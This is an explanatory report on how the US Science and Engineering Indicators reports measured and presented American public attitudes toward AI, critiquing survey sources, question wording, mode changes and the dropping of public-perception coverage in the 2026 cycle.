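# Public Attitudes Toward AI in the US Science and Engineering Indicators

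## The Indicators reports and where AI appears in them

*Science and Engineering Indicators* (the Indicators) is the official series of statistical reports on American science and engineering. Its subjects include research spending, university degrees, the technical workforce and patents. For decades, one part has also covered what the public thinks of science and technology. The 2022 and 2024 editions of that part each have a section on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI figures come from polls and experiments by other organisations, while federally funded surveys supply long trends on science in general. The published list of reports for the 2026 edition includes none on public attitudes.

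### Who writes them

The National Science Board governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research and education in science and engineering. The law that created NSF requires the Board to send the Indicators to the president and Congress every even-numbered year, according to the preface of *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (National Science Board, 2026). The Board also advises the president and Congress on science policy, and the president fills its 24 seats from academia, government and the private sector (NSF press release, *Public trust in science remains high, but engagement is low*, February 2024).

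The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical agency inside the NSF, compiles the statistics with the help of contractors, and board members guide the work. According to the acknowledgments in the National Science Board's 2022 report on public attitudes, *Science and Technology*, Amy Burke of NCSES led the project. Staff of two research companies, SRI International and RTI International, helped with the writing, the tables and the literature review. Most of the named outside reviewers were academics, but one was Cary Funk of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation whose AI surveys NCSES cites in the next edition. The 2024 report, also titled *Science and Technology*, lists Brian Southwell and Benjamin Schneider as its authors. Southwell, a specialist in public understanding of science at RTI International, worked under contract to NCSES,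 and Schneider is an NCSES analyst.

The Board describes the Indicators as "policy-relevant, policy-neutral". The reports present data relevant to policy decisions but do not recommend any. They can give the share of adults who know about some use of AI, but they do not address whether people are right to worry about it or whether Congress should regulate it. The Board argues for policies in separate documents. In February 2024, for example, it approved "Talent is the Treasure", a companion policy paper based on Indicators data (National Science Board, *Approved Minutes Plenary Open Session 487th Meeting*, 2024). In the press release for the 2024 public attitudes report, Daniel Reed, then the Board's chair, calls for more investment in science education.

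Neutral reporting of this kind still requires a good deal of judgement about which technologies to cover and which polls to cite. The 2024 edition of NCSES's *Public Perceptions of Science and Technology*, the part of the report that contains the AI section, describes its topics as examples, chosen because they had been prominent in public discussion and useful data existed for them. AI is therefore not a fixed indicator the way research spending is.

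### Which surveys supply which figures

Three successive surveys supply the long-term trends on science in general. The first was the NSF's own Survey of Public Attitudes Toward and Understanding of Science and Technology (the NSF survey). The University of Michigan then asked the questions once, in 2004. Since 2006 they have been part of the General Social Survey (GSS), a national survey of adults that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972.

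| Years of science trend data | Survey | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–2001 | NSF survey | Face to face before 1982, then by telephone |
| 2004 | University of Michigan, Survey of Consumer Attitudes | By telephone |
| 2006–2018 | GSS | Mainly face to face, with some telephone interviews |
| 2022 | GSS | In person, online or by telephone |

The switch from separate surveys to the GSS is easy to miss because, in the running text of the 2024 report, NCSES credits the GSS with measuring perceptions of science since the late 1970s. The note under the first chart in that text does list the separate surveys, as do the supplementary tables of the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2022), which describe the surveys' questions as "identical or similar". The GSS has asked about confidence in the leaders of institutions, including scientists, since 1973. But according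 to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), the NSF only began adding its questions on science and technology to the GSS in 2006.

NCSES took the AI figures from the Pew Research Center and the manufacturing company 3M rather than from these three surveys. Pew questions a standing panel of US adults called the American Trends Panel, and 3M commissions a poll called the State of Science Index. NCSES also used academic work, including a 2019 analysis by Zhang and Dafoe of a poll of 2,000 adults. Fast and Horvitz measured how *The New York Times* wrote about AI over 30 years, which is evidence about newspapers and only indirectly about the public. Other studies were experiments on how far people rely on a car that parks itself and on what makes them trust robots. Such experiments can show what affects a person's trust, but they were not designed to estimate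 how many Americans hold a view.

For that second purpose, a survey needs a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The GSS samples by area, choosing places at random and then households within them. It covers adults who live in households, and an interview takes about 90 minutes, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Perceptions of Science in America*. Pew recruits its panel at random and then draws people from the panel for each survey. In the 2018 edition, the Board noted that this extra step often makes response rates lower than in a good telephone survey. It still accepted such panels because they met its rule for the chapter, which was to use only probability samples.

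Known chances of selection make it possible to calculate a *margin of error*, the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Suppose that half of a simple random sample of *n* people give some answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults about AI. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points for a sample of that size, but Pew's published margin is 1.6 points. Published margins are usually somewhat larger because weighting the answers to match the population reduces precision. A result of 50% in this survey therefore represents a value between 48.4% and 51.6%. For a change between two surveys of the same size and design, the margin is √2 times as large, or about 2.3 points, so a rise from 50% to 52% could be due to chance alone.

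The margin of error covers only chance in sampling. It does not account for badly worded questions, possible differences in opinion between people who take part and people who refuse, or the *survey mode*, which is how people answer (face to face, by telephone or online). Mode matters because some people will enter in a web form what they would not tell an interviewer, and because each mode misses different people. In 2018 the Board considered face-to-face surveys the best way to reach people with low incomes or little education.

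The table above contains three changes of survey mode, each between years that a reader might want to compare. NORC designed the 2022 GSS so that researchers could measure the effect of the newest change. According to NORC's *2022 General Social Survey Data Released to Public*, it was still working out how the change affects trends when it released the data. Pew's panel has been more uniform. It was entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, with tablets and data plans for adults who had no internet at home. Since then, Pew has interviewed some people by telephone.

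### AI from edition to edition

Through 2018, Indicators was a single large volume with a chapter on public attitudes. The 2018 chapter has a section on specific issues, whose headings in the contents list are the environment, climate change, energy, genetically engineered food, nanotechnology, stem cell research and cloning, and animal research. The energy part includes a chart of views on nuclear power. There is no heading for AI or robots, and the closest material is a sidebar on privacy "in the world of Big Data". The chapter's table of survey sources lists nanotechnology among the subjects of the GSS science questions, but not AI.

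In 2020 the Board split the Indicators into a set of reports, one of them on public attitudes. The introduction to that report, NCSES's *Science and Technology*, gives the GSS as the primary source and lists environmental issues, climate change, genetically modified food and nuclear energy as the specific subjects. The executive summary by NCSES (2020) identifies genetically engineered food and nuclear energy as the technologies that worried people more than before. AI is in neither list. The choice of source probably explains part of this, since a report based mainly on one survey is limited to what that survey asks, and the GSS science questions dated from a period when nanotechnology and modified crops were the new technologies in dispute.

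AI first appeared as a named subject in the 2022 edition of NCSES's *Public Perceptions of Science and Technology*, which lists "artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, and automation technology" among topics of recent interest, next to COVID-19 research and citizen science (research in which members of the public take part). The 2024 edition kept the section, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Automation Technology", alongside neurotechnology, climate change, water contamination and science education. The heading covers chatbots, warehouse robots and self-parking cars, and the studies in the section are similarly varied.

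The 2024 report acknowledges that survey research on the AI systems released since 2022 had not kept up with the news coverage, and that much about how people see AI "remains undocumented". ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, and the available polls included Pew surveys from December 2022 and March 2023. The gap was reasonable for a report published in February 2024, but it means that the most recent official account of American opinion on AI describes a public still new to these systems.

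The 2024 round of the GSS, the survey behind the Indicators' long trends, included at least one question about AI, on worry that it will displace workers. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026), a paper in a student journal, analyses the answers of 1,074 adults. The answers came too late for the 2024 Indicators report, and a single round is not enough to show a trend.

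### The 2026 cycle

The obvious home for the new GSS data would have been a 2026 public perceptions report, and there does not seem to be one. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* page, as it stood in July 2026, lists three thematic reports for the cycle:

- *Discovery: R&D Activity and Publications* (July 2025)
- *STEM Talent: Education, Training, and Workforce* (February 2026), where STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics
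- *Translation to Impact: U.S. and Global Science, Technology, and Innovation Output* (May 2026)

The last entry on public perceptions is from February 2024. The summary that the Board published on May 4, 2026 has no heading on public attitudes in its contents list, no survey results on them in its executive summary, and neither Pew nor NORC in its list of references. It covers AI as an industry and a field of research, reporting, for example, that American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023 and that inventors in China received the most international AI patents in 2024.

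In May 2024 the National Science Board voted unanimously to replace nine thematic reports with three, on talent, discovery and "translation/impact". According to the Board's *Approved Minutes Plenary Open Session 488th Meeting* (2024), the purpose was to streamline the reports and make the data easier to access. At the February meeting Maureen Condic, chair of the responsible committee, had said the goal was to make the Indicators as useful as possible and to reach a wider range of users. In May she also told members that they would need to review the outlines of the new reports carefully to keep key indicators and avoid losing data.

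These reasons explain having fewer reports, but neither in the minutes nor in the resolution did the Board give a reason for leaving out public opinion. The official notice of the vote, by Veysey (2024), in *Major Actions and Approvals at the May 1-2, 2024, Meeting*, repeats the terms of the resolution and adds no explanation. Other subjects can be traced into the new structure. *Translation to Impact* incorporated key indicators from two of the 2024 reports, one on invention and innovation and one on high-technology production and trade, according to Riaz (2025) in *National Science Board Advances Indicators 2026 Report*. There is no comparable account of where the public perceptions material was supposed to go.

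Cobb (2026), in *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*, reports that the 2026 summary came out ten days after all 22 sitting members of the Board were dismissed. The dismissals do not explain the three-report plan, because the Board had adopted it almost two years earlier. All three reports were finished or nearly finished by the time of the dismissals.

The subject could still return in another form. The 2024 resolution provides for "special topic" releases in each cycle, and the National Science Board's (2025) agenda for a committee meeting on December 15, 2025 includes a vote on one for 2026 but does not specify the topic. The resolution also provides for a data dashboard to preserve the breadth of indicators that the Board considers relevant and of high quality. A dashboard suits the long GSS series, which are percentages by year, much better than the AI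 section, which was mostly prose about one-off polls and experiments.

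## Long-running questions about science in general

The Indicators track general opinion of science through a few short questions, the oldest of which dates from 1979. None of the questions mentions AI, but they are the longest record of how Americans regard new science and technology. How well they indicate opinion on AI depends on how stable the measurements are and how closely people's views of science match their views of a single technology.

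### Three questions and their trends

The *benefits-versus-harms question* opens with the remark that scientific research "has produced benefits and harmful results". People then say whether, "on balance, the benefits of scientific research have outweighed the harmful results" or the harms have been greater. Opinion changed little over 39 years in the series that NCSES published in 2022. The share choosing benefits was 70% in 1979 and 74% in 2018, and it stayed between 68% and 79% in the intervening years. The share choosing harms was 11% in 1979 and 10% in 2018. The four-point rise in the benefits share is barely larger than the textbook margin of error for a change between samples of these sizes, about 3.3 points, and the true margin is somewhat wider.

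The other two questions ask people whether they strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with a statement. The statements are "Science makes our way of life change too fast" and "Because of science and technology, there will be more opportunities for the next generation". The table gives responses for selected years, in percent.

| Year | Benefits outweigh harms | Harms outweigh benefits | Life changes too fast | More opportunities |
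|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 70 | 11 | 53 | – |
| 1992 | 73 | 16 | 38 | 82 |
| 2004 | 79 | 12 | 33 | 85 |
| 2006 | 70 | 6 | 44 | 90 |
| 2014 | 69 | 9 | 52 | 89 |
| 2018 | 74 | 10 | 49 | 92 |
| 2022 | – | – | 47 | 88 |

In the 2024 report, NCSES extended the data on the two statements to 2022, but it gave results for the benefits-versus-harms question only up to 2018 and referred readers to the previous edition.

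The largest change in the benefits-versus-harms series, between 2004 and 2006, probably reflects differences in interviewing and has little to do with opinion. The benefits share fell by nine points and the harms share halved, while the share answering "about equal" rose from 3% to 17%. Interviewers do not offer "about equal" as a choice, so people have to volunteer it. According to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), the most likely cause is that interviewers at the University of Michigan in 2004 and at NORC in 2006 differed in how willing they were to accept that answer. Among people who did pick a side, the share choosing benefits rose from 87% to 92%. Measured approval of science therefore fell by nine points or rose by five, depending on whether the "about equal" answers are included.

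### A rise of 12 points or of 9

The pace of change is the only subject on which NCSES reports a lasting shift towards worry. In its 2022 report, NCSES compares an average of 38% for 1995–99 with 50% for 2014–18, a rise of 12 points. In its 2024 report, it compares 41% for 1995–2012 with 50% for 2014–22, a rise of 9 points. Both reports give the same percentages for the years they share. The rise is smaller in the 2024 report because its baseline adds later surveys, including a reading of 51% in 2010, to the three from the 1990s used in the 2022 report.

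Other baselines are just as easy to defend and give smaller changes. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 with 2014–18 (2022 report) | 38 | 50 | +12 |
| 1995–2012 with 2014–22 (2024 report) | 41 | 50 | +9 |
| 2006–12 with 2014–22 (GSS years only) | 46 | 50 | +4 |
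| 1979 with 2014–22 | 53 | 50 | −3 |

The GSS-only comparison is the most informative because it stays within one survey. It suggests that much of the reported rise comes from joining the GSS to the older telephone surveys. Agreement rose from 33% in 2004 to 44% in 2006, when face-to-face interviews replaced telephone ones. The National Science Board therefore wrote in 2018 that it was difficult to know whether there was an underlying trend.

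Between 2004 and 2006, agreement also rose for two statements favourable to science: that it brings more opportunities (85% to 90%) and that the federal government should fund basic research (82% to 87%). Agreement with both critical and favourable statements would be unlikely to rise if the public had really become more negative about science. More likely, people agree more readily when an interviewer is in the room, or interviewers recorded fewer "don't know" answers. The 53% from 1979 is consistent with this explanation, since that survey was also face to face. The evidence is circumstantial, because the survey organisation changed at the same time as the survey mode.

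Even within the GSS, the figure fell from 51% in 2010 to 42% in 2012, then rose to 52% in 2014. Sampling error would account for only about three points of each swing. Because the figure varies this much, an average of three or four surveys depends a good deal on which ones it includes.

### The move to online answers

The GSS changed its mode again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when NORC ran the 2021 round online. NORC used the same mix of modes in 2024 as in 2022. The published series for the two statements have no 2021 figure, so the relevant comparison is between 2018 and 2022. Agreement that life changes too fast went from 49% to 47%, which could be chance. Agreement with the statement about opportunities fell from 92% to 88%, which sampling error alone would not easily explain.

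In *What's New in 2024*, NORC recommends that anyone who publishes results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 state that differences from earlier years "may be due to actual change in concept over time", to the new methods, or to both.

A change in who takes part in the survey could affect the results, because opinion of science varies greatly with education. The National Science Board reported that in 2016, 52% of adults who had not finished high school thought science did more good than harm, compared with 94% of those with graduate degrees. If the survey missed more people with little schooling, measured approval of science would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. NORC weights its results to match census figures on education, age, race and region, which should remove much of this error. But weighting cannot correct for people who answer differently online than face to face.

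To test part of the problem, NORC randomly assigned people in its 2022 sample to be offered either the online questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that the order significantly affected costs, but both orders produced equivalent estimates. NORC repeated the experiment in 2024 and reports that the conclusions did not change.

This is good evidence that results from 2022 and 2024 do not depend on which mode comes first. It is weaker evidence about 2018, because both groups in the experiment took a mixed-mode survey rather than the old, mainly face-to-face one. If online answering shifted both groups' results by the same amount, comparing the groups would not detect it. NORC has kept its warning in place despite the result.

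NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists no module on attitudes to science. The 2024 round kept the questions on confidence in scientific leaders and on government spending on science, but the latest data for the "too fast" and "more opportunities" questions are from 2022, and the latest for benefits versus harms are from 2018.

### Can opinion of science stand in for opinion of AI?

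Even without these defects, the trends would be a poor guide to opinion on AI, because people can think well of science and badly of a particular technology. For example, about six in ten Americans supported nuclear power as one way to provide electricity in 2010, but only about four in ten did by 2016, according to the National Science Board. Over the same years, the share who thought that the benefits of science outweigh its harms went from 69% to 72%.

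Attitudes toward genetically modified crops show a similar split. In the 2016 GSS, more than four in ten adults considered modifying crop genes "extremely" or "very" dangerous, a higher share than in earlier rounds. In the same survey, 91% expected science and technology to bring more opportunities.

These national totals don't show whether the people who approve of science are also the ones who worry less about a given technology. The National Science Board examined this in a sidebar to the 2018 chapter and concluded that the association between general and specific attitudes is "at best, small". It used the 2016 survey, in which the same people answered both kinds of question on five-point scales, and estimated how much the answer to one question changes, on average, when the answer to another changes by one point.

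On average, people who viewed science one point more favourably rated the danger of nuclear energy and modified food about 0.2 points lower. Their ratings for water pollution, industrial air pollution and global warming differed by less than 0.01 points. The strongest believers in the benefits of science are four points from the strongest doubters, so the two groups would differ by an average of about 0.8 points in how dangerous they consider nuclear power, which is less than one step on the scale. The link persisted when the Board controlled for education, but it is too weak to predict one answer from the other.

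The association was somewhat stronger for nanotechnology. People who viewed its benefits one point more favourably scored, on average, 0.3 points higher on the belief that science would make life better and 0.5 points lower on the belief that science makes life change too fast. The Board suggested that people may rely on their general attitudes when asked about something new to them. If that is correct, people's opinions of science may have shaped their opinions of AI most strongly when few had used it, and the link should have weakened since. This is conjecture, because the 2016 analysis did not include AI.

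A direct measure of attitudes toward AI would be easy to construct. The documentation entry *nanowill* reproduces a version of the benefits-versus-harms question that the GSS used for nanotechnology. After a one-sentence description of the technology, respondents say whether its benefits will outweigh its harmful results or the reverse. The 2024 variable list has no equivalent question about AI.

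### The Digital Societies module

The 2024 GSS did include a module called Digital Societies from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of research organisations that ask people in many countries the same questions. NORC says the module ran for the first time in 2024. Most of it concerns internet use, online news, privacy and who benefits from digital technology, but it ends with a short set of questions on AI.

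The ISSP's international questionnaire, *2024 Digital Societies I* (2023), defines AI as "the ability of a robot or computer to perform tasks commonly associated with humans", which is broad enough to include a factory robot. Respondents then say how worried they are that in the next 10 years machines, computer programs and AI will "take over many of the jobs done by humans", choosing from five answers that range from very worried to not worried at all, with a neutral one in the middle. In two further questions, they rate how comfortable they would be with having a medical operation performed by a robot and with being driven in a driverless car, from 0 ("totally uncomfortable") to 10 ("totally comfortable").

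Three more questions on the comfort scale were optional for each country. They concern being unable to tell whether information comes from an AI or a person, having to communicate with an AI when no person is available, and being unable to check whether an AI's output is accurate. The United States did not use these questions, which are the closest to most people's experience of chatbots. The NORC variable list for 2024 contains the questions on jobs, robot surgery and driverless cars, but none of the optional ones.

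NORC collected the answers between April and December 2024, and about half of the 3,309 people in the main sample received the module. Banerjee found that 69.1% of adults were very or somewhat worried about jobs (95% confidence interval 65.2% to 72.8%). For the other questions, the entries *aimed*, *aidrive* and *nextgen1* in an online guide to GSS variables give unweighted counts. The percentages below leave out people who did not choose an answer.

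| Question | US result, 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that machines, programs and AI will take over many jobs | 69% very or somewhat worried | 1,074 people, weighted |
| Comfort with an operation by a robot | 36% chose 0, 25% chose 6 or higher | 1,546 people, unweighted |
| Comfort with being driven in a driverless car | 45% chose 0, 17% chose 6 or higher | 1,566 people, unweighted |
| "Technology provides more opportunities for the next generation" | 76% agreed or strongly agreed | 1,577 people, unweighted |

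The jobs figure needs some caution. According to Banerjee's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), 1,536 people answered the question, but the analysis dropped 462 of them because they lacked usable answers to other questions. Those dropped included everyone who never uses the internet. A simple estimate of how many people worry could have kept all 462, and it is hard to guess whether leaving them out raised or lowered the figure.

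The 2024 statement about opportunities resembles the old one but differs in two ways, so the lower agreement in 2024 (76%, compared with 88% in 2022) is not evidence of a decline. The new statement mentions only technology, whereas the old one mentions science and technology. The new question also includes a "neither agree nor disagree" option, which 17% chose, while the old question had no middle option. Among people who took a side in 2024, 92% agreed.

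The module also shows directly that many people are both optimistic about technology in general and worried about AI. Since 76% expect technology to create opportunities and 69% worry about jobs, at least four in ten must do both, even allowing for the slightly different samples. Estimating the link precisely would require a new analysis. Banerjee's statistical model includes general views of technology, but the code in *Supplementary Materials* appears to mislabel them. It shows 353 people in the reduced sample strongly agreeing that technology provides opportunities, although only 339 did so in the whole survey. The variable seems to measure agreement with a different statement, that technology makes life easier. The code also appears to reverse the scale of a third statement, that technology does more harm than good.

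The module's first round provides a starting point for tracking opinion on AI, but the next round may be years away because ISSP modules tend to return about once a decade. The national identity module, for example, ran in 1995, 2003 and 2013, then returned in 2024 as part of a combined module.

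## The AI surveys and experiments cited in the 2022 and 2024 reports

The AI sections of the two reports cite six surveys of American adults, a review of polls on health care, four studies of how people deal with self-parking cars and robots, and one study of newspaper coverage. The surveys date from June 2018 to March 2023, and four of the six predate ChatGPT. NCSES gives a few results from each but rarely the full question, and in several cases the question's wording changes what the result means.

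### What people knew about AI

In both editions, NCSES reports that 22% of Americans said they knew "nothing" about AI, 62% "some" and 17% "a lot". The figures come from 3M's State of Science Index for 2020. According to *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024), 3M asked "How much do you know about each of the following terms?" and listed AI alongside genetic modification, blockchain and the Internet of Things. The interviews for the 2020 index took place between August and October 2019. 3M's *2020 Survey Summary* gives a margin of error of 0.83 points for the average of 14 countries. That implies about 14,000 interviews, or roughly 1,000 in the United States if the national samples were of similar size.

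NCSES treats these answers as a sign that Americans were unsure how to define AI. But people were rating their own knowledge, and someone who claims to know "some" may still have the wrong idea of what AI is. A survey that both editions cite for other purposes provides better evidence. For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018 through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten use AI or machine learning.

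Among the 493 people assigned "AI", 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% picked driverless vehicles. Only 28% picked recommendations from Netflix or Amazon, and only 36% picked Google Search, compared with 52% of the people assigned "automation". In 2018, then, people associated the term AI more with machines that talk or move than with software that ranks and recommends. Some of the low figures reflect inattention, since only 68% of those assigned "robotics" picked industrial robots.

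Another survey tested factual knowledge. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* describes a YouGov poll of 2,700 adults in February and March 2020. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports results that appear to come from the same poll. Adults answered about four of nine factual questions correctly on average, and the university classes 13% as knowing nothing at all about AI. By comparison, 22% told 3M that they knew nothing, so some people who say this probably know a little.

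### Support for developing AI

Zhang and Dafoe first defined AI for all respondents as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and added that AI can do so without explicit human instructions. Each respondent then saw five examples, drawn at random from a list of 14, and said how much they supported or opposed the development of AI.

In total, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% did not know. In both editions, NCSES describes the supporters as "nearly half", which somewhat overstates 41%. It also reports the neutral and unsure groups but leaves out the 22% who were opposed.

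The examples may have encouraged support. They included translating languages, blocking spam, diagnosing diseases and detecting plagiarism. Identifying people from photos was perhaps the most contentious example, and the list did not include weapons or explicitly mention job losses. Because everyone saw the examples, the survey cannot show how people would have answered without them.

The poll also used a nonprobability sample, which the Indicators had previously avoided. YouGov interviews people who have signed up to take surveys. For this poll, it interviewed 2,387 people and used matching to select 2,000 who resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford research group that ran the study. Such a sample is still not a probability sample, although matching and weighting can make it resemble the population.

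NCSES calls the result consistent with a Pew survey in which about half of Americans said AI had mostly been good for society. Pew interviewed 1,502 US adults by telephone in October 2019, as part of a survey of 20 countries and territories. Pew's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that 53% of American men and 40% of American women called AI a good thing, which puts the overall figure at about 46%. Pew also found that about as many Americans called it a bad thing, which neither edition of the Indicators mentions.

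Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one in the 2018 survey, while about as many people judged AI's effects good as bad in the 2019 survey. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Pew defined AI as computer systems "designed to imitate human behaviors", which is less appealing than a list of useful products. It also asked whether AI's effects so far had been good or bad, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked about further development and offered a neutral answer.

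### Careful management

The most lopsided AI result in either edition is that 82% of Americans think AI or robots should be carefully managed. Zhang and Dafoe adapted the question from a 2017 European survey. To test whether the wording mattered, they randomly assigned each person one of three statements, which differed only in whether they named AI, robots or both as technologies "that require careful management".

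| Technology named | People | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 656 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
| AI | 667 | 84.4 | 4.5 |
| Robots | 677 | 82.0 | 7.6 |

The largest gap in agreement is 2.9 points, and chance could produce a gap of about 4 points between groups of this size. Naming robots therefore made no detectable difference. This is useful for a section that covers AI and robotics together, but it applies only to this statement.

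The experiment did not test the phrase "careful management", which is hard to disagree with. Enthusiasts might want careful management so that AI succeeds, and opponents so that it does less damage. NCSES cites the 82% as evidence that support for AI is conditional, but Zhang and Dafoe showed the statement to all respondents, including opponents, and did not ask whether anyone's support depended on management. The statement also did not specify who should manage AI or how.

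The same survey contained more direct evidence of worry. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. About a third of respondents (34%) expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option whose wording included possible human extinction, while 26% expected it to be good. Neither edition of the Indicators includes this result. Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

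### Weather forecasts, skin cancer and news articles

For the 2024 edition, NCSES added results from a Pew survey of 11,004 adults, conducted December 12–18, 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Pew asked whether people had heard of nine specific uses of AI. Those who had heard of a use rated it as a major advance, a minor advance or no advance for its field.

NCSES reports that 46% of adults had heard of AI that predicts extreme weather, and that 50% of those people called it a major advance. It is easy to remember this as half of Americans being impressed by AI weather forecasting, but the second percentage applies only to the people counted in the first. The share of all adults who had heard of the technology and considered it a major advance is

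0.46 × 0.50 = 0.23, or 23%.

The table shows the same calculation for the other two uses for which NCSES gives awareness figures. The ratings come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | "Major advance", among those who had heard | Both, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather | 46% | 50% | 23% |
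| Detecting skin cancer | 22% | 52% | 11% |
| Writing news articles | 33% | 16% | 5% |

Weather prediction and skin cancer detection have almost the same rating, but twice as many adults view weather prediction favourably because twice as many had heard of it.

The 23% who called AI weather prediction a major advance are a share of all adults, but the 54% who had not heard of it did not rate it. If they had, the total could have been anywhere from 23% to 77%. It would probably have been below 50%, because people who have heard of AI products tend to be better educated, and better-educated people tend to view AI more favourably. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no education beyond high school.

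NCSES suggests that people judge AI technologies by how they affect personal safety and well-being. The results for weather and news articles fit this explanation, but some of Pew's other results do not. Only 30% of those who had heard of AI that helps set doses of pain medication called it a major advance, and only 19% said so of chatbots that offer mental health support, though both affect well-being directly. The highest rating, 59%, was for AI that predicts the structure of proteins, which is remote from most people's lives.

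Another explanation, which fits the nine ratings at least as well, is that people value AI for analysing large amounts of data and doubt it where they expect human judgement or care. In a later survey, the Pew Research Center found Americans more open to AI in weather forecasting and drug development than in personal matters such as religion and matchmaking. Surgical robots fit this explanation less well, since 56% of those who had heard of them called them a major advance.

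### ChatGPT in its fourth month

The only survey in either edition that names ChatGPT is one that Pew conducted among 10,701 adults on March 13–19, 2023. NCSES reports that 58% had heard of ChatGPT but that only 14% "had used it to learn something new". *Pew Research Center's A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried (2023)* reports that 14% of all adults had used ChatGPT for at least one of entertainment, learning something new, or work. It also reports that 14% of *those who had heard of it* had used it to learn something new, which is about 8% of all adults (0.58 × 0.14). The matching percentages may explain why NCSES described overall use as use for learning.

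The 2024 report's account of how useful people found ChatGPT is accurate but emphasizes the negative responses. Among people who had tried it, 35% called it extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very or not at all useful. NCSES combines the last two groups and reports that 66% found it somewhat useful at most, while Pew combines the first two and reports that a majority found it at least somewhat useful (35% plus 39%, or 74%).

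### Polls on health care

The 2024 edition also cites a systematic review by Beets, Newman and colleagues (2023), *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They searched two databases of research articles and an archive of opinion polls for nationally representative US surveys on AI published between January 2010 and January 2022. Citing the review, NCSES reports that Americans tend to expect AI to advance medicine, and that about half do not know of specific ways health care already uses it. As an example, NCSES cites a 2020 YouGov study, apparently the poll of 2,700 adults described above, in which 48% of respondents had little or no awareness that AI could make diagnosis more efficient.

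A review like this is stronger evidence than a single poll, because a finding that recurs across surveys is less likely to depend on one question or sample. But because of its cut-off date, it does not cover people asking a chatbot about their symptoms.

### Self-parking cars and robots

Both editions suggest that opinion of AI may change as people gain experience with it. The evidence comes from two studies on cars by Tenhundfeld and colleagues and two on robots by Sanders and colleagues.

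Tenhundfeld and colleagues had people use the automatic parking feature of an electric car. They measured reliance by recording whether people stepped in to stop the car from parking itself. People intervened less as they gained experience. Sanders and colleagues found in 2017 that people who had interacted with robots before trusted them more. In a 2019 study, they had people choose between a human and a robot for various tasks. People more often chose the robot for work likely to result in death, and the human for routine warehouse work, citing jobs and income.

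The parking studies are the best evidence for the suggestion, because they followed people as their experience grew. But they found a change in reliance on one feature, which is different from approval of the technology. A driver can learn that a car parks well and still oppose driverless taxis. The 2017 robot study is weaker evidence because people who already trust robots may be more likely to seek them out. The 2019 study did not test experience. It showed that preferences depend on the task and on who might lose a job, which is closer to what opinion polls on AI measure.

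Zhang and Dafoe's survey contains a more relevant comparison, about attitudes to AI itself, that NCSES does not use. Among people with experience of computer science or programming, 58% supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. Zhang and Dafoe still found a difference after controlling for education, income, gender and other characteristics. The comparison has the same weakness as the 2017 robot study, since enthusiasts are more likely to learn programming.

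Later polls make it doubtful that the public will view AI more favourably as more people use it. By 2026, half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in summer 2024, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to Pew figures reported in Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*. Individuals may still warm to AI as they use it, but testing that would require following the same people over time.

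### What changed between the editions

The 2024 section repeats every survey and experiment from the 2022 section and adds newer ones.

| Survey | Interviews | US adults | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 | Both |
| 3M, knowledge of AI | August–October 2019 | About 1,000 (estimate) | Both |
| Pew Research Center, good or bad for society | October 2019 | 1,502 | Both |
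| YouGov, AI in diagnosis | February–March 2020 | 2,700 | 2024 |
| Pew Research Center, nine uses of AI | December 2022 | 11,004 | 2024 |
| Pew Research Center, ChatGPT | March 2023 | 10,701 | 2024 |

NCSES also removed two findings from Zhang and Dafoe: that support for AI rises with education, and that trust varies among the organisations developing it. The 2022 edition had reported the second finding incompletely, singling out universities as relatively trusted. In the survey, 50% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, but 49% had that much confidence in the US military.

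The closing summary hardly changed between the 2022 and 2024 editions. Both conclude that "many Americans lack awareness about AI or feel uncertain about it", that they also feel "some conditional optimism", and that the vast majority have some concern about how the technology will be managed. Both also say that much about people's view of AI "remains undocumented", so that remark was not a response to ChatGPT. The 2024 edition added only an acknowledgement that survey research lagged behind the news.

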